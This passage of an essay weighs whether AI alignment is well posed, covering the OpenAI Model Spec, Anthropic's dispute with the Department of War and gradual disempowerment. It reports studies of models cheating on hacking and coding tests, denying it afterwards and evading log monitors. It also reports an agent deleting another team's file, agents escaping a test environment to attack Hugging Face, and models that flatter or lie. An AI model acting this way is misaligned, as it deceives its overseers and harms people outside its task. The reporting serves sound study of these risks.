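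Only some real cheating seems to be as plain as that. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Under the baseline instructions, the models cheated 33.0 per cent of the time, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. Under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. That drop of about three quarters supports the critic, but the remaining cheating is harder to blame on vague instructions. Eight models still cheated their way to a pass under the strictest wording, and for four models the instructions made cheating more common.

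In its cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute counted as cheating only actions that went outside a task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited. It ran 475 tests on each model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Unlike the models Greenblatt questioned, most did not admit to cheating when asked afterwards. The institute regards its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the logs may miss some cases.

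Other results are more ambiguous. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. One could fairly read that instruction as permission, but it is harder to excuse the 34 per cent that cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the same cheat.

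The noon argument supports only a minimum standard. A woman who asks an AI whether to leave her job may want reassurance, candour and a push in the same evening, so several incompatible answers would each respect something she wants. One of Mowshowitz's commenters wants the AI to explain any difference between what he said, what he meant and what is best for him. Such an explanation would help her, and it would have been enough for the programmer, but it is less useful for an agent that has to make thousands of small decisions overnight.

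### Why the question still matters to those who fear extinction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how some people who fear extinction react to the question "aligned with whom?" They have just explained that everyone is about to die, and their listener starts thinking about "monkey politics" and a fight over "the poisoned banana". Carlsmith had some sympathy with them, because the question can divide people and encourage a race, and the answer won't matter if everybody is dead.

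But he thought they could not simply dismiss it, because their own argument raises it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that human value is fragile. If a very powerful system pursued our values to the extreme but left out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, the result might be one perfect experience repeated for ever, which he considers worthless. Carlsmith noticed that this argument could apply to people as well as machines. Some of his friends endorse values much like the ones Yudkowsky gave as examples of disaster. If small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, one person's ideal future may be worthless to another, and a perfectly obedient AI would only determine whose ideal is realised. People's values might converge if they all reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith called this a "thus-far-undefended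 empirical hypothesis".

Carlsmith did not accept the bleakest version of this reasoning, and thought many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that maximizes paperclips. A commenter added that the same reasoning seems to imply that ordinary population growth is bad, since every birth adds someone with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power.

The comparison led Carlsmith to suggest thinking of alignment less as a problem about values and more as one about the balance of power, which is fairly close to Cowen's view of checks and balances. He also saw that this could give false comfort. Suppose many AIs hold nearly all the power, each pursuing a different goal, such as staples or thumbtacks. They might trade with one another and keep one another in check, and all the humans might still be dead. For the balance to protect people, some of the powerful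 systems have to act in people's interests, and somebody has to know how to build those systems.

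## Whether the two problems can be kept apart

The deleted tests show that disobedience and disagreement are different. But a company training a model has to deal with both at once, because it can't train a model to obey in general. It must decide whom the model should obey and what the model should do when those people want different things.

### What OpenAI trains its models to do

OpenAI publishes its decision in the Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness to intent "the foundation of this approach".

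The Spec ranks the people whose intent counts. OpenAI comes first, with some rules that nobody else can override, followed by the developers who build products on the model, and then the users. Suppose an airline builds a booking assistant and tells the model to discuss only travel. A passenger who asks for help with a divorce will probably get a polite refusal, even if the request is clear. The model should also refuse the airline if it asks how to make a bomb.

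So OpenAI's target is closer to "what the user intends, unless the developer or OpenAI has ruled it out" than to "what anyone intends". According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. OpenAI argues that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For example, a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without a lecture. Drawing the line so that models help with tobacco but not bombs seems reasonable, but OpenAI still chose where to draw it. One of the three goals in the Spec's preamble is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", so the company's own interests also influence the target.

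This weakens the separation less than it might seem to. OpenAI says one reason it publishes the Spec is to help people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", which is close to Mowshowitz's distinction. If the booking assistant insults a passenger, engineers have a bug to fix, but if it refuses to discuss the divorce, it is working as designed, and the passenger has to persuade somebody to change the design. A company can also decide how its model should behave and still fail to get that behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec. One cause is that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

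The two problems are harder to separate when no written rule applies. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. But the company had conceded in March that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. So whoever grades a model's judgment during training is deciding questions of value case by case, even if nobody has written the answers down.

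Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec much like the old one, which he had considered solid. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. People are most likely to disagree about the difficult cases, so a Spec that explains only the easy ones leaves part of the target undefined, and the model's behavior there will be whatever training happens to produce.

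He also regretted that OpenAI had demoted the control of side effects from a rule that users can't override to one that they can. The storage agent in Gray Swan's test, which deleted another team's file, shows what is at stake. Whether a user may tell an agent not to worry about such damage is a question about other people's interests, and better obedience won't answer it. (Mowshowitz passed on the opinion of Claude Opus, which he had consulted, that the change makes no practical difference.)

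For a single user, OpenAI has chosen something close to doing what the person means, which is one of Mowshowitz's ten meanings of "aligned". If someone is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but it should not treat its guess about his later feelings as his decision. Mowshowitz says Anthropic puts more emphasis on character and virtue in the document that guides Claude. The two companies have access to much the same techniques but chose different targets, which is some evidence that choosing a target and hitting it are separate problems.

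### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, approached Anthropic about adding Claude to an internal platform. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) traces the dispute to a clause in the company's terms that barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The department wanted wording that allowed "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept that wording.

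Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026) defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said today's models are not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

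The government's case was about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. Amodei had already agreed that the department makes military decisions. He and the government disagreed about whether a supplier may refuse to sell its product for particular uses.

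President Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth had issued separate designations under two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety and blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned in October, and Morse expected the full appeals court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

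Even if Anthropic had already solved the technical problem, and Claude did exactly what its principal intended, the two sides would still have disagreed about whose orders should count. If the principal were the department, Claude would compile files on Americans when told to, and Amodei's first objection would stand. Claude would refuse if the principal were Anthropic, and the department would still have its complaint.

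Better alignment methods might even have made things worse, because they would give Anthropic a firmer hold on each new version of Claude and so increase the power that worried the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's reasoning. The department had pointed to Anthropic's power to "alter system guardrails and model weights" (the weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions for ever. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

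The weapons exception is different because a model that could be trusted to select targets correctly would have removed much of Amodei's stated objection, though he also wanted oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. The same contract clause therefore involved both a value conflict and a technical problem. People could distinguish the two in principle, but the negotiators couldn't settle one without the other.

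Cowen's general views don't clearly favour either side. He wants American dominance, which is a reason to give the military the best models on whatever terms it likes, but he also distrusts his own government, which is a reason to welcome a supplier that refuses to help with surveillance. The case supports his remark about "anarchy" inside the federal government, since a president and two courts gave different answers within seven months. Someone who trusts existing institutions could still be reassured that the courts gave answers, and that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco judge's conclusions under the narrower law.

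The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. This point is more awkward for Cowen. Competition between AI companies protects people partly because the companies can offer different terms, and it protects people less if the largest customer can punish a company for its terms. Mowshowitz's distinction explains why better engineering could not end the dispute, but it doesn't show who should have won.

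### When every AI obeys

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper that both Cowen and Mowshowitz discussed, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues described how AI could lead to a bad outcome even if it is obedient. They argued that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight, so a ruler who starves the workforce soon loses the harvest and the army.

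AI could remove that need one job at a time. A factory owner might prefer to keep her human managers, but if a rival replaces his with AI and cuts his costs by a tenth, she must do the same or close. When businesses across the economy make the same choice, income moves from workers to whoever owns the machines. Governments then draw their taxes from AI companies and depend less on their citizens' goodwill. With less money and leverage, citizens find it harder to pass laws that would protect them, and the next round of replacement goes faster. The owner never wanted this result, even though her AI did what she asked throughout.

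Cowen's question about when humans were ever in control leaves out part of this problem, because rulers have depended on people who did not control them. A medieval king needed his peasants' grain. Cowen's other answer, that cheap copies will spread AI among many human owners, is stronger. Pensioners already live on shares in companies they don't run, and broad ownership could replace lost wages in the same way. That works only if governments keep protecting the property of people whose labour and taxes they no longer need. Some oil states have looked after citizens in roughly that position, but others have not.

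Mowshowitz made a related point in August 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. He argued that a 95 per cent chance of alignment means at least a 5 per cent chance of doom. This lower bound assumes that every failure of alignment is fatal. If catastrophe also followed a fifth of the time when alignment succeeded, a figure invented here for illustration, the total risk would be 5 per cent plus a fifth of 95 per cent, or 24 per cent. Most of it would come from cases where alignment succeeded.

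He described the choice that would remain as a dilemma. If one power dominates AI, it doesn't have to fear a more ruthless competitor, so it can accept some inefficiency and keep parts of life for human decisions. But a small group then decides for everyone. If many powers compete, nobody decides, and each has to hand more and more to its AIs to keep up. "None of these decisions are good," he said. "All of them sound terrifying." He thought that people who understand the danger of concentrated power tend to choose against it without noticing that they have given up the solutions to the danger of competition.

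This argument supports much of Cowen's case. Under it, perfect obedience would still leave open who controls the systems and what rules govern them, and his worry about the corruptibility of any single mind in charge remains serious. It does not support the claim that alignment is ill-posed, since it starts by supposing that people have achieved alignment. It also counts against Cowen's remedy, because the competition he relies on is what pushes the factory owner to replace her managers.

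### Which problem comes first

Mowshowitz could reply that the order of the two problems matters, because institutions can govern only systems that someone can direct. A fine for insider trading changes what an AI trader does if its owner can make it stop. If she can't, she can pay the fine or switch it off, but the law can't make it trade honestly. Mowshowitz's favourite legal instrument has the same limit. He would hold developers strictly liable when an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, and leave them to work out how to prevent it, which amounts to a ban if nobody knows how.

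"Only" is too strong. Zoos keep tigers that nobody can direct, and the law just requires a good cage. Institutions could confine AI the same way, as long as the cage holds. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The supposedly closed test environment had internet access and, by Mowshowitz's account, nobody looked at it for a week. Cowen could fairly call that a failure of management. Mowshowitz thought it mattered much more that the agents had tried to hack their way out at all, since a cage that stops today's agents may not stop stronger ones.

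Obedience comes first only in the sense that rules for AI users achieve little without it. Institutions still cannot wait. A method for making AI obey would be available to anyone who could pay for it, and the Department of War was already demanding wider use of Claude while surveillance law was out of date.

Cowen's reliance on competition would be more convincing if customers punished disobedient AI. To some extent they do, and Mowshowitz credited reliability with part of Anthropic's success. But he also gave two counterexamples from OpenAI. GPT-4o flattered its users so much that a loud group still demands its return, and people put up with o3's frequent lies because it was the smartest model available. The wide spread in Gray Swan's cheating rates also suggests that a company can sell an unreliable model for some time. Mowshowitz was more hopeful about misleading safety claims, which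 he expected users to expose within days. Markets seem to work best against faults that, unlike flattery, annoy customers.

The two views lead to different research budgets. If Cowen is right, companies will pay for much of the technical work themselves because it improves their products, and extra money should go to studying how AI systems will check and balance one another, the question he raised in the Star Tribune. If Mowshowitz is right, the market won't fully make up the shortfall in technical research, which deserves much more money. He also wants AI companies to pay for speculative work on entirely different designs, which he considers nearly free at their scale. But the 24 per cent example gives him a reason to fund research on Cowen's question as well.

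How much the race with China matters depends partly on the technical problem. It makes little difference which country builds the most powerful systems first if nobody can direct them. If somebody can, the winner's intentions matter a great deal and Cowen's case for an American lead becomes stronger, so progress on alignment could make racing more tempting.

As an easy first step, Mowshowitz would waive antitrust law so that AI companies could test one another's models and make safety agreements. He would then open the same channels to China and prepare ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. He also asked listeners to imagine being offered, in 2020, a much lower risk of catastrophe in return for using only models three months behind the best. He thought anyone should accept, since the same future would arrive three months late. To slow development, he would limit training runs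 and the computing power that companies can use on unreleased models, rather than delay public releases, which might only widen the gap between what companies use privately and what everyone else can see.

Cowen could answer that waiting three months is much worse if China does not wait too. Mowshowitz thinks that good odds require almost unprecedented international cooperation, so if Cowen's pessimism about such cooperation is correct, the outlook is also worse. They might still agree on a test. Cowen told Patel that he would change his position if cooperation turned out to be very possible, and engineers and diplomats can find out whether America and China can check each other's large training runs.
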